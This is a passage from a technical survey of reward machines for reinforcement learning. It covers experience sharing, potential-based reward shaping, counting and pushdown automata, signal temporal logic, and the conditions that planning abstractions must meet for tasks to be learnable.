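| 12 × 9 office world | 225,140 | 272,080 | 3,125 |
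| 15 × 15 maze | 9,910,340 | 82,000 | 5,630 |

The huge gap in the maze comes mostly from differences in exploration. The maze has a nearby coffee machine with a reward of 1 and a distant one with a reward of 1,000, and QRM kept going to the nearby one for millions of steps. R-Max avoided this without sharing anything between reward machine states. Comparing R-Max with QR-MaxRM isolates the benefit of using the reward machine's structure, a factor of 12 to 87.

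### Computing extra rewards from the machine

Sharing experience doesn't make the reward itself any less rare. Camacho and colleagues therefore add small rewards along the way, which they compute from the machine. As the boat race showed, extra rewards can change the task. To avoid this they rely on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

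r′ = r + γ · Φ(next) − Φ(current)

The extra terms don't change which policies are optimal. Their discounted sum over a run from x₀ to x_T is γᵀ · Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀), because the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is 0 where the run ends, the sum is −Φ(x₀), which is the same for every policy.

To find a useful Φ, Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a tiny MDP of its own, in which the agent can produce any label it likes at every step. They start with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeat this update until nothing changes, a method called value iteration:

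v(u) ← max over σ of ( r(u, σ) + γ · v(t(u, σ)) )

The potential is then Φ(s, u) = −v(u). For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, v(u₁) is 1, because the agent could deliver on the next step, and v(u₀) is 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. No reward can follow u₂ or u₃, so their values are 0. The potentials of u₀, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are therefore −0.9, −1.0, 0 and 0, which gives these rewards:

| Transition | Original reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
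|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ → u₀, still no coffee | 0 | 0 − 0.81 + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| u₀ → u₁, gets coffee | 0 | 0 − 0.9 + 0.9 | 0 |
| u₀ → u₂, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ → u₁, carries coffee | 0 | 0 − 0.9 + 1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ → u₂, breaks a decoration | 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| u₁ → u₃, delivers | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |

The agent gets nothing for picking up the coffee. The incentive lies in the rate afterwards, which rises from 0.09 to 0.1 per step.

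### Why breaking a decoration doesn't pay

A reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration looks like a mistake. To see that it isn't, take the earlier run with labels ∅, {o}, ∅, {c}, ∅, {o}, in which the agent delivers on the sixth step. Its shaped return is

0.09 + 0.9 · 0.09 + 0.9² · 0.09 + 0.9³ · 0 + 0.9⁴ · 0.1 + 0.9⁵ · 2 ≈ 1.49

The original return was about 0.59, so shaping has added 0.9. In a second run, the agent immediately steps on a decoration. It receives 0.9 and then 0 forever, so its shaped return is 0.9. The original return was 0, so shaping has again added 0.9. Delivering still returns about 0.59 more than stepping on a decoration.

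An agent that wanders forever without coffee also ends up with 0.9, from 0.09 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). Breaking a decoration is therefore worth exactly as much as never delivering, as it was under the original rewards, but an agent that breaks one gets the whole 0.9 immediately.

If u₂ had a worse potential than u₃, say −1, an episode ending in u₂ would leave an extra term of −γᵀ in the sum. This term depends on what the agent did, so the theorem would no longer apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that all terminal states must have the same potential for this reason, so this kind of shaping can't be used to favor a good ending over a bad one.

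Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that, for tabular Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged. If the table starts at 0, an agent with shaped coffee rewards learns exactly like an unshaped one whose entries start at −0.9 in u₀ and −1.0 in u₁. Breaking a decoration leads to a value of 0, so at first it looks better than everything else. This apparent advantage fades as the agent corrects the other entries.

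### The experiments

Camacho and colleagues compared plain Q-learning on the product, QRM, and QRM with shaping in the office world (four tasks), the Minecraft-like grid (ten tasks) and the water world (ten tasks). They ran each method 30 times in each environment. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and it switched tasks after every episode. QRM learned much faster than plain Q-learning in all three environments. Shaping gave a further clear improvement in the two grid worlds but none in the water world, the only environment that needed neural networks.

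The setup favoured QRM somewhat, because QRM used every step to update the machines of all the tasks, whereas the Q-learning agent learned each task separately. When Toro Icarte and colleagues later trained agents on just the coffee-and-mail task, CRM still beat plain Q-learning, but by a smaller margin. Alechina and Logan consider standard algorithms on the product to be often sufficient for simple tasks.

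In those later experiments, shaping again helped CRM and plain Q-learning in the grids. One reason may be that every Q-table entry started at 2, although no policy can earn more than 1 on the coffee task. By Wiewiora's result, shaping has the same effect as lowering those starting values to 1.1 and 1.0, which are much closer to the true values. In the water world with ten tasks, shaping made every method worse.

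*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account so far of what goes wrong. It tests the same −v potential with neural networks on simulated drones and a robot arm. Early in training, the agent learned to crash the drones into the edge of the world, because ending the episode brought the same kind of immediate reward as breaking a decoration. The agent took about 10 million steps to catch up with one trained without shaping, and did only slightly better after that. A table could start with the potentials in it, but a network has to learn them before the false attraction goes away.

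With the robot arm, agents failed to learn both with and without this shaping. The potential depends only on the machine state, so it is constant until the agent completes the next step of the task. It can't help an agent that never picks up the first cube.

### Other ways to reward progress

Value iteration over the machine also assumes that every transition is equally easy to bring about. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) instead treats the transitions as random, starting from a prior guess about their probabilities, and uses the resulting values as the potential.

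Kwon and colleagues drop potentials and reward progress directly, which is riskier. In their example, an agent has 25 steps to collect two flags and gets a reward of 1 for each. One policy reaches the first flag in 10 steps and never gets the second, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Another takes 16 steps to reach the first flag and 4 more to reach the second, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34. The first policy has the higher return but doesn't finish the task. To correct this, they check the success rate at intervals and, if it is low, raise the reward for the stages the agent hasn't reached. After one such change, the second flag is worth 101, and the policy that finishes the task has a much higher return than the one that doesn't.

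Finitely many changes to the rewards are provably enough for some optimal policy to be able to get as far through the task as any policy can, though it may be very unlikely to get there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates such changing rewards from fixed potentials over machine states, which inherit the 1999 guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies.

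In tests, this adaptive method generally did better than QRM and CRM with shaping, most clearly on impossible tasks, such as delivering to a blocked office. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because if no policy can finish, every policy earns 0 from the original machine, and shaping that preserves the optimal policies gives the agent no reason to prefer partial progress. In an office world with unreliable actions, QRM and CRM did better, possibly because the adaptive method led the agent to a nearby coffee that made the rest of the route longer. *RLAF* (2025) moves further from handmade rewards by using the automaton to generate preferences between runs and training a reward model on those preferences.

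Cloete and colleagues keep the potentials but let them vary within a machine state. For each proposition, someone supplies a rough measure of how close it is to becoming true, such as the distance between a gripper and a cube. These potentials, combined with a new way of representing tasks to the network, raised success rates in their hardest environment from near zero to between 75 and 97 percent. A poor measure can slow learning, but it can't change which policy is optimal.

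## Specifications with memory, counting and real-valued signals

A finite machine that reads true-or-false events can't express some tasks that people want to reward. For example, an agent may have to return exactly as many items as it took, or a controller may have to keep a temperature below 80 degrees for ten seconds.

Suppose a machine with m states rewards correct returns, whatever the number of items. Of the m + 1 runs in which the agent takes 0, 1, 2, … or m items, at least two must leave the machine in the same state, say the runs with three and five items. From then on the machine gives the same rewards for the same events, so if it rewards returning three items after taking three, it also rewards returning three after taking five. If the agent can never take more than ten items, a finite machine is enough because it can have a state for each count, but every higher limit needs a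 larger machine.

The temperature task fails instead because a reward machine counts steps, not seconds. A chain of ten states can measure ten seconds if every step lasts one second. But if steps last between 0.3 and 2 seconds, ten steps can take anywhere from 3 to 20 seconds, and the labels don't show how long they took. A labelling function can turn a thermometer reading into the proposition "below 80", but this proposition doesn't record how close the temperature came to the bound, since 79.9 degrees and 20 degrees produce the same event.

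### Counters and stacks

One remedy for the first problem is to give the machine a counter. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) lets each transition add a fixed integer to the counters and depend on whether a counter is zero. In its example, an agent on a grid with lettered cells visits A until, after a random number N of visits, A turns into B. The agent then has to visit B, and after that C exactly N times. The machine needs two states and one counter. It adds 1 for each A, changes state at B, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives a reward of 1 when the count is back to zero. With two counters, such a machine can compute anything a computer can. People can write these machines by hand, and Bester and colleagues also had large language models write them from task descriptions in ordinary language.

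A pushdown reward machine has a stack instead, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, give the transition and reward functions the top symbol z as an extra input:

t(u, σ, z) = (u′, ζ) and r(u, σ, z) ∈ ℝ

Here ζ is a string of symbols that replaces z. If ζ is empty, the machine removes the top symbol. The full definition also includes the stack's alphabet Γ and its starting symbol, and it allows transitions that read no event.

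In their main example, the agent has to find a treasure in a maze and go back to the start by the same route. On the way out, the machine puts each move on the stack. After "up, up, right" and the treasure, the stack holds right, up, up, with the latest move on top. The agent now has to move left, the opposite of the top symbol. The machine then removes that symbol, and the next two moves have to be down and down. Reaching the start with the last correct move earns 1, and a wrong move earns −1. A two-line grammar describes all the correct runs:

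S → P x
P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

The letters u, d, l and r are the four moves, t is the treasure and x is the starting point. Each rule for P puts an outward move before the rest of the run and the opposite move after it, so the example above becomes u u r t l d d x.

The tasks that these machines can reward are the deterministic context-free languages, which a machine with one stack can check in a single pass without guessing. They include all tasks that can be checked with one counter, but not all those that can be checked with two. Varricchione and colleagues supplied the machines in their experiments themselves. They suggest synthesizing machines from LR(k) grammars, which compilers use to read programming languages and which translate easily into pushdown automata, but leave this to future work.

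### How much of the stack to observe

The reward is Markovian only if the learner observes the environment state, the machine state and the whole stack. In the maze, paths of up to ten moves produce 4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4¹⁰ different stacks, or about 1.4 million. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that observe only the top k symbols. With k = 1 there are five cases: the four moves and the empty stack.

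Hiding the rest of the stack can make the best available policy worse. If the stack lists rooms to clean and each needs different supplies, the agent should fetch all the supplies in one trip, which requires seeing the whole list. A theorem guarantees that the best policy observing only the top k symbols is optimal if states of the product MDP that differ only below those symbols always have the same optimal value and the same best actions. Checking this condition requires computing the optimal values and, in practice, limiting the stack's length, for example to the longest stack an episode can produce. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof needs only the agreement about actions. In the maze, a longer stack means a longer way back and so a lower discounted value, but the best action is the same.

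Counters don't avoid the growth. Varricchione and colleagues prove that any counting automaton that checks whether a sequence comes back in reverse needs exponentially many counter settings in the sequence's length. They also compared agents in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. With plain Q-learning, the agent that observed one symbol learned the task in all three mazes, but the agents that observed the whole stack or the counters succeeded only in the smallest. The comparison partly measures computing speed, because a time limit could cut episodes short. The counting automaton stored the path as a single base-4 number, which took exponentially many operations to build by repeatedly adding constants.

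The stack also worked better than a neural network's learned memory on the larger of two maps in a version of the water world. The agent first touched eight numbered balls. Then, in reverse order, it had to touch one of two other balls for each, depending on whether the number was odd or even. The agent with the machine consistently completed the task from the 20th training episode on, while an agent with a recurrent network, which has a learned memory, made no progress.

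### Formulas that store numbers

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds reward machines from formulas in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a language for checking the behaviour of running software. An RML specification consists of event types and a term. Event types are patterns that match events and can extract data from them. For example, move(x, y) matches any movement and stores its direction and distance. The term combines event types through sequence, choice, repetition and if-else conditions.

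As in the LTLf construction with formulas as states, a monitor rewrites the term after each event, and what remains is the machine's state. The difference is that RML terms can contain numbers. The task "any number of a's, then equally many b's" needs two definitions:

- A⟨n⟩ is an a, followed by either A⟨n+1⟩ or B⟨n−1⟩.
- B⟨n⟩ is a b, followed by B⟨n−1⟩ if n is above 0 and by nothing otherwise.

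| Events so far | Remaining term |
|---|---|
| none | A⟨1⟩ |
| a | A⟨2⟩ or B⟨0⟩ |
| a a | A⟨3⟩ or B⟨1⟩ |
| a a b | B⟨0⟩ |
| a a b b | nothing, the task is complete |

After each event, the monitor also outputs a verdict on whether the run satisfies the specification so far and whether that can still change. Rewards depend on this verdict. In the experiments, the agent received 100 for success, −40 for failure, and an extra 10 whenever the term changed. Unlike potential-based shaping, a flat bonus like this is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

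The learner has to observe the remaining term. An earlier system, RMLGym, hid it, so the reward wasn't Markovian for the agent. In a 1,000-episode test on a four-letter task, RMLGym didn't learn reliably, but the version with the visible term did, even without the bonuses. There is no convergence theorem for the general case, because a term that stores numbers can take infinitely many forms. The experiments used tasks in which the term can take finitely many forms.

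In the largest test, a cell showed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, then C, and then D N times. With RML, it learned the task for every N. Counting automata failed for every N above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had written them for values up to 3. The result therefore reflects how easy the task is to specify, since an RML event type accepts any number, whereas a counting automaton needs a separate event for each. A rule such as "go to C if A appeared fewer than M times, otherwise to D" takes a formula of constant length in RML, but a number of branches proportional to M in the other two kinds of machine. The short formula doesn't shrink the learner's table, because each stored count is still a separate state.

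### Thresholds and clocks

Handling thresholds alone takes only a small change to the reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) puts arithmetic conditions such as "temperature < 80" directly on the machine's transitions, so nobody has to write a labelling function. The machine still has finitely many states, and Krug and Neider prove that Q-learning with it converges under the usual conditions. Like stacks and stored numbers, these conditions do not measure time, so the machine cannot express "for ten seconds".

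*About Time* adds clocks to reward machines. A transition can require a clock to have reached a certain value, such as 10, and can reset it to zero. The agent chooses how long to wait before each action, and the learner observes the clock values. If these values are whole numbers, the product MDP is finite and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy.

With real-valued time, an optimal policy may not exist. In one example, the agent must wait before moving, however briefly, and loses reward while it waits. Waiting 0.1 time units gives a return of about 11.13, and the return approaches 11.3 as the wait gets shorter, but not waiting at all gives −3.7. Because there is no shortest wait, a policy can only come within some small ε of the limit. A second theorem shows that Q-learning on a finite set of clock regions finds such a policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1. People write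 these timed machines by hand.

### Signal temporal logic

Formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) combine inequalities about real-valued signals with temporal operators that carry time intervals. The temperature task is G[0,10] (T < 80). Every formula has a robustness, a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For T < 80, the robustness is 80 − T. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the values they combine, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. The temperature task therefore has a robustness of 3 if the temperature peaks at 77 within the ten seconds, and −2 if it peaks at 82.

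Using robustness as the reward makes the reward non-Markovian, because robustness depends on the whole interval. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, made the last τ environment states part of the learner's state. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, point out that this turns m states into m^τ. With 100 grid cells and τ = 10, that is 10²⁰ states. They replaced the history with a flag for each part of the formula. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, likewise used flags with finitely many values, and proved that a run satisfies the formula exactly when a final flag equals 1. Flags work only for formulas with limited nesting. To use the 2016 method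 as a baseline for general formulas, *TGPO* (2025) had to add the entire trajectory to the state.

### Signal formulas as events

Two constructions from 2026 connect STL to reward machines. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, April 2026) keeps the machine handwritten and uses STL formulas as its events. For example, a transition might require a formula's robustness to be at least β.

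During an episode, the final robustness is often unknown, so a monitor computes a range that must contain it. Suppose the highest temperature in the first four of the ten seconds is 77. The final robustness can't exceed 3, but it could be lower. If the temperature then reaches 82, the upper end of the range drops to −2, so the violation is certain. The machine's transitions compare one end of the range with a threshold. Several machines can run side by side, and the agent receives a weighted sum of their rewards.

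The learner observes the states of all the machines and can also observe the robustness of short formulas over a sliding window. These observations don't fully restore the Markov property. For example, the lowest margin of the last ten seconds doesn't show when that low point will leave the window. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give no convergence theorem, and they recommend short formulas for events. In a driving simulator, they used "too close to another car for ten steps" as an event but checked hundred-step formulas only when evaluating the agent.

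Their cart-pole experiment shows what timed events can add. The cart had to go to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there with the pole upright. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents settled for 2 per step and never left the left side. A second machine therefore ended the episode if this formula became true:

F₍₁₀₀,₂₀₀₎ G₍₀,₃₀₀₎ (x < 0)

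The specification describes a cart that moves to the left at some point between steps 100 and 200 and stays there for 300 steps. All ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000 with the second machine, while some ended at around 800 without it.

In a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, the agent's mean reward on the largest grid was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 without it, with five runs for each. On a 7 × 7 grid there was no difference. This is weak evidence about STL, because having the key and opening the door are ordinary true-or-false events, and the baseline had no reward machine.

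### From a signal formula to a machine

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, August 2026) translates the formula itself. It starts with an existing construction that turns the formula into an alternating timed automaton with one clock. At an "or", this automaton follows one branch, which must succeed, and at an "and" it splits into copies that must all succeed. For the rule "whenever the temperature passes 80, bring it back down within ten seconds", the automaton starts a copy with a fresh ten-second timer each time the temperature is above 80, while another copy keeps monitoring the temperature.

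The reward machine stores the copies in a list. Each entry has a clock reading and a probability for each of the automaton's states. A copy that splits divides its probability equally between its successors. The construction treats measurements as slightly noisy, so a value near a threshold satisfies the inequality only with some probability. The learner observes the list and the time since the last observation. It makes the "or" choices through extra actions. At each step, the reward is a constant r times the total probability in accepting states.

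In the published example, r is 0.1 and the agent has to reach the region between positions 3 and 5. From some point on, it must return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The agent commits to this rule at the first step.

| Position | Time since last observation | Watching | On a timer | Back in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
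| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Position 3.1 is just inside the region, and the noise model gives a probability of 0.6 that it is inside. Of the remaining 0.4, 0.2 stays in the watching state and 0.2 moves to a new timer. By the last row, that timer has reached 1.2, so the 0.1 probability still on it counts as failure, even though the agent is now well inside the region.

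Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. Few policies meet that condition, because a run returns 1 only if it earns the full reward at every step, and a task like visiting two places in order gives no reward until the second visit. Returns below 1 are hard to interpret, because splitting a copy also splits the reward. For example, an agent that permanently violates the formula by breaking a "whenever" rule once can still collect half the reward at every later step.

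The experiments used five simulated control tasks, from the cart-pole to a robotic hand, each with one position signal x. The agent had to reach x > 3 and then x < −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of reaching either side. The baselines received the formula's robustness as their reward, and for memory they had either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a recurrent network. On the easier version, agents with the machine quickly learned to satisfy the formula and did better than the baselines in four of the five environments. On the harder one, the baselines got much worse, while agents with the machine still satisfied the formula at optimal or nearly optimal rates. Since the baselines differed in both reward and memory, the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

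### What the extra memory costs

The clearest measurements of size and learning time are in *About Time*, which compares whole-number and real-valued clocks on the same tasks.

| Task | Clocks | Product states | States explored | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | whole-number | 51,000 | 1,050 | 184 s |
| Taxi, first machine | real-valued | 1,402,500 | 3,148 | 356 s |
| Taxi, second machine | whole-number | 127,500 | 910 | 50 s |
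| Taxi, second machine | real-valued | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 s |
| Frozen lake | whole-number | 13,056 | 1,693 | 40 s |
| Frozen lake | real-valued | 2,242,368 | 5,763 | 85 s |

The first taxi task has 500 environment states and a six-state machine, so the product would have 3,000 states without clocks. Products with real-valued clocks were 27 to 183 times larger than those with whole-number clocks, but learning took only about twice as long because the agent never reached most of the states. All runs had the same limit of 300,000 steps, so the learning times mostly reflect computation per step, not how soon the agent found a good policy.

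Sharing experience between machine states also takes more computation, because the hypothetical updates must cover different stacks or clock readings as well as different states. *About Time* considers only clock readings close to the real one and keeps the 15 most rewarding alternatives. Varricchione and colleagues use only stacks that have already occurred in training. This worked well for deliveries on a 20 × 20 grid, where an agent observing the whole stack learned to make eight deliveries with shared updates and failed without them. In the larger mazes, there were so many stacks that training ran out of time. Donnelly and colleagues don't yet share experience between terms, and their agent learned more slowly than a counting automaton that shared experience, for the values of N that both could handle.

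For STL, the drawback is a longer input to the neural network. Bozkurt and colleagues limit the list to 50 entries and treat any further copy as a failure. With a five-state automaton, as in their example, each entry has six numbers, so the full list has 300. That isn't much shorter than the 500 past signal values given to the largest baseline, although a history of complete environment states would be far longer. A formula that starts many timers at once can fill the list, and the agent then loses reward even if it meets every deadline.

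## The abstraction of the environment and the conditions it must meet

Specification languages with stacks, clocks or real-valued signals can express more tasks, but a specification still contains only the facts its writer put into it. A separate abstraction of the environment supplies the missing facts by listing the high-level steps available, when each is possible and what it changes. A program can then work out which steps lead to a given goal. The abstraction is usually a planning domain for a single agent and can be a game structure for a team.

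### Planning domains

A planning domain consists of a set of facts, which planning researchers call fluents, and a set of planning actions. Each fact is either true or false, and the set S of true facts is the high-level state. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true (pre⁺) or false (pre⁻) beforehand, and effects, which are facts that become true (eff⁺) or false (eff⁻). Performing it in state S gives

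S′ = (S \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

In their 2024 paper, Varricchione and colleagues describe the bridge game with four facts and five actions:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| get-wood | – | has-wood | – |
| get-grass | – | has-grass | – |
| get-iron | – | has-iron | – |
| use-factory | has-wood, has-iron | has-bridge | has-wood, has-iron |
| use-toolshed | has-wood, has-grass | has-bridge | has-wood, has-grass |

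A planning task adds an initial state and a goal. Here the initial state is the empty set and the goal is has-bridge. The sequence get-wood, get-grass, use-toolshed is a plan because it reaches the goal, passing through {has-wood} and {has-wood, has-grass} before ending in {has-bridge}. If the agent should fetch gold from across the river instead, the designer changes the goal and adds one action, get-gold, with has-bridge as its precondition.

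The domain is much simpler than the game. The maps in the experiments had 41 × 41 cells, and a single get-wood action could take dozens of moves. The domain omits distances, so a planner can't compute which bridge is quicker to build from the agent's current position. It also omits quantities, so an agent with one piece of wood is in the same high-level state as an agent with five.

### Game structures for teams

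A planning domain like this one has a single actor. For teams, Varricchione and colleagues (2026) use an epistemic concurrent game structure. "Concurrent" means all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the joint action determines the next state. "Epistemic" means the structure records which states each agent can't tell apart.

Their main example has three agents in a 10 × 10 grid with coloured walls. Pressing a button lowers the walls of the same colour, and the task is to get agent 1 to a goal cell. The game structure has five states:

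| True in this state | Joint action that leads on | Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes | Agent 3 observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 presses yellow | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| yellow | 2 presses green | yellow | yellow | nothing |
| yellow, green | 2 and 3 press red | yellow | yellow, green | green |
| yellow, green, red | 1 goes to the goal | yellow, red | yellow, green, red | green, red |
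| yellow, green, red, goal | – | yellow, red, goal | yellow, green, red | green, red |

Agent 1 observes the same thing in the second and third states, so it can't choose different actions in them. A strategy is called uniform if every agent chooses the same action in states where it observes the same thing. Here agent 1 waits in both states until it observes that the red button is down.

These five states stand for up to a million combinations of positions (100³). Each joint action in the game structure also has only one possible outcome, whereas a move in the real grid takes an agent to the wrong cell with probability 0.2.

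### Connecting the abstraction to the environment

The labelling function connects the two levels. A high-level state abstracts a real state if exactly the same propositions are true in both. All the cells where an agent might stand with an empty inventory therefore correspond to one high-level state.

In the 2026 paper, the label of a step lists the propositions that have changed. When agent 1 moves from cell (1, 0) to (2, 0), where the yellow button is, the label is {yellow⁺}. A minus sign marks a proposition that has become false. The effects of high-level actions have the same form, so a reward machine built from a plan or a team strategy can detect from the labels when the agents have completed a step of that plan or strategy.

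*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) also gives each planning action a condition that ends it. In its office world, get-coffee ends when the agent has coffee, and deliver-coffee ends when the agent is at the office, whether or not it has coffee. Deliver-mail has the same ending condition as deliver-coffee, so the agent can learn one policy for walking to the office and use it for both deliveries.

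### Whether the agents can do the task

A plan is useful only if the agents can carry out its steps in the real environment. The 2026 paper turns this requirement into two definitions:

- An abstraction is **safe** if every transition in it, from a state q to a state q′, has a joint policy that implements it. Agents who follow this policy from any real state abstracted by q eventually reach some real state abstracted by q′.
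- A task is **learnable** if the abstraction is safe and the team has a uniform strategy that achieves the task from some state of the abstraction.

The agents can perform one step after another because the condition holds "from any real state". The first step's policy may end in many different real states, and the second step's policy works from all of them.

"Learnable" is a somewhat misleading name, because the definition only requires that a strategy exists. It doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the corresponding policy, or do so in a reasonable time. The definition is met even if the strategy works from only one high-level state, which may not be the one where training starts.

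Suppose the factory in the bridge game is on an island that the agent can't reach. No policy can implement use-factory, so the domain isn't safe. A planner that works only from the domain may still return the plan "wood, iron, factory". If the resulting machine gives its only reward for finishing this plan, every policy earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. It could have built the other bridge at the toolshed instead.

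The definition can also reject useful abstractions. If the map has a pit that the agent can't climb out of, an agent in the pit with an empty inventory has the same label as one outside it. No policy can get wood when starting from either place, so the domain isn't safe, even if the agent could easily avoid the pit. Adding a fact for being in the pit, and allowing the other actions only when that fact is false, would solve this.

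In the definition, "eventually" presumably means with probability 1, which Illanes and colleagues state explicitly in a similar condition. In the button game, an agent could in principle keep slipping into the wrong cell forever, but this reading allows that because the probability is 0. A 1% risk of irreversible failure on an unavoidable step, however, would make the abstraction unsafe.

### Whether the agent does it in the best way

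Safety doesn't ensure that the abstraction contains the best way of doing the task. For that, the 2024 paper defines a goal-adequate planning domain. It calls a policy goal-optimal if it reaches the goal in the smallest number of real actions. A domain is **goal-adequate** if it meets two conditions:

- The goal consists of facts in the domain.
- A goal-optimal policy encounters all the labels of some plan for the goal, in an order consistent with that plan.

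If the domain is goal-adequate, a machine built from all the partial-order plans has an optimal policy that is also goal-optimal. This follows because the best policy in the real environment passes through the steps of one of the plans, so the machine doesn't rule it out.

Leaving out a resource can break this condition without making the domain unsafe. Suppose the agent starts at position 0 in a corridor, with wood at 1, grass at 3, the toolshed at 4, iron at 10 and the factory at 15. The quickest way to get a bridge takes 4 steps and uses grass. If the designer omits grass and the toolshed, the only remaining plan uses iron and takes 15 steps. This smaller domain is safe because the agent can carry out every action in it, but it isn't goal-adequate because the 4-step policy never collects iron. An unnecessary precondition can also break the condition. For example, if get-gold requires a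 bridge but there is also a short path around the river, every plan includes a bridge that the agent doesn't need.

A domain can also be goal-adequate without being safe. If the domain contains both bridges but the factory is actually unreachable, the best policy in the real environment still follows the plan with the toolshed. A machine built from all plans includes that plan, whereas a machine built from a single plan might include only the impossible one.

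| Condition | What must exist | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe abstraction | a real policy for every high-level transition | the agents can carry out each step | whether the steps achieve the task, and how quickly |
| Learnable task | a safe abstraction and a strategy within it | the agents can do the task | whether there is a better way |
| Goal-adequate domain | a plan that some best real policy follows | the machine built from all plans allows a best policy | whether the other plans are possible |

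An older meaning of "safe" in this field does concern the quality of the policy. In the taxi example from *RePReL*, by Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, an agent on its way to pick up a passenger can ignore where that passenger wants to go. Their method may treat two real states as the same only if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each abstract state. Q-learning can then find the best policy for each step, although the sequence of steps may still be poor. The bridge domain would not meet this condition, since a cell next to the wood and a cell far from it have the same high-level state.

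### Steps that pass through a forbidden state

The definition of a safe abstraction covers where a policy starts and where it eventually arrives, but not what happens in between. This omission matters for tasks that require the agent to avoid something.

Suppose the only corridor to the coffee has a decoration across it. The abstraction contains a step from "no coffee" to "has coffee", and the proposition d is true only while the agent is on a decoration. An agent following a real policy can walk over the decoration and pick up the coffee. On the way, d becomes true and then false again, and the agent ends in a state abstracted by "has coffee". This policy implements the step if the definition is read literally.

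The abstraction then contains a strategy for delivering the coffee without d ever becoming true, so the task counts as learnable even though no policy can do this in the real environment. A machine built for this task enters an error state when the agent steps on the decoration and gives no reward from then on, so every policy earns 0.

Varricchione and colleagues write that their assumptions ensure that every task with a strategy in the abstraction also has a policy in the real environment. For tasks with a condition to maintain, this holds only if the definition is read more strictly, so that the condition also holds during each step. They may intend this, since they explain that the policy causes the same events as the high-level transition, but the definition doesn't include it. An older planning system by Ryan, which Illanes and colleagues describe, required an action's preconditions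 to hold throughout the action.

A designer can also avoid the problem by recording lasting damage. If the proposition "a decoration is broken" stays true once a decoration breaks, the agent arrives in the state "has coffee, decoration broken". The high-level step should end in a different state, so the abstraction doesn't meet the definition.

### Steps with side effects

Illanes and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their experiments. In their Minecraft-like grid, an agent that carries wood past a tool bench automatically turns the wood into a plank, even if it needs that wood for something else. The planning domain doesn't include this side effect.

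Their condition for a correct model, called consistency, would rule this out. It requires the optimal policy for each planning action to finish with probability 1 and to have exactly the effects listed in the domain. This is stricter than safety, which requires only that a suitable policy exists. If the shortest way to the iron leads past the tool bench but a detour avoids it, the get-iron step can be part of a safe abstraction and still violate consistency.

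The stricter condition suits their method because they train the policy for each step only to reach that step's end condition. The policy for getting iron, for example, isn't trained to keep the wood. They prove, for two kinds of reward function, that if the model is consistent and a plan exists, the best policy following the plan reaches the goal with probability 1. They note that consistency is hard to establish because it concerns the behaviour of optimal policies in a complex environment, and they don't assume it outside the proofs.

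The experiments suggest that an inconsistent model can remove the benefit of planning. On the last task in the office world, an agent with a partial-order plan came within about 10 steps of the optimum after 70,000 training steps. An agent with the same high-level actions but no plan needed at least 1.8 million steps to find a comparable policy. In the Minecraft-like grid, where the model was wrong, the partial-order plan gave no advantage. The tasks there were also harder in general, so the side effects may not explain the whole difference.

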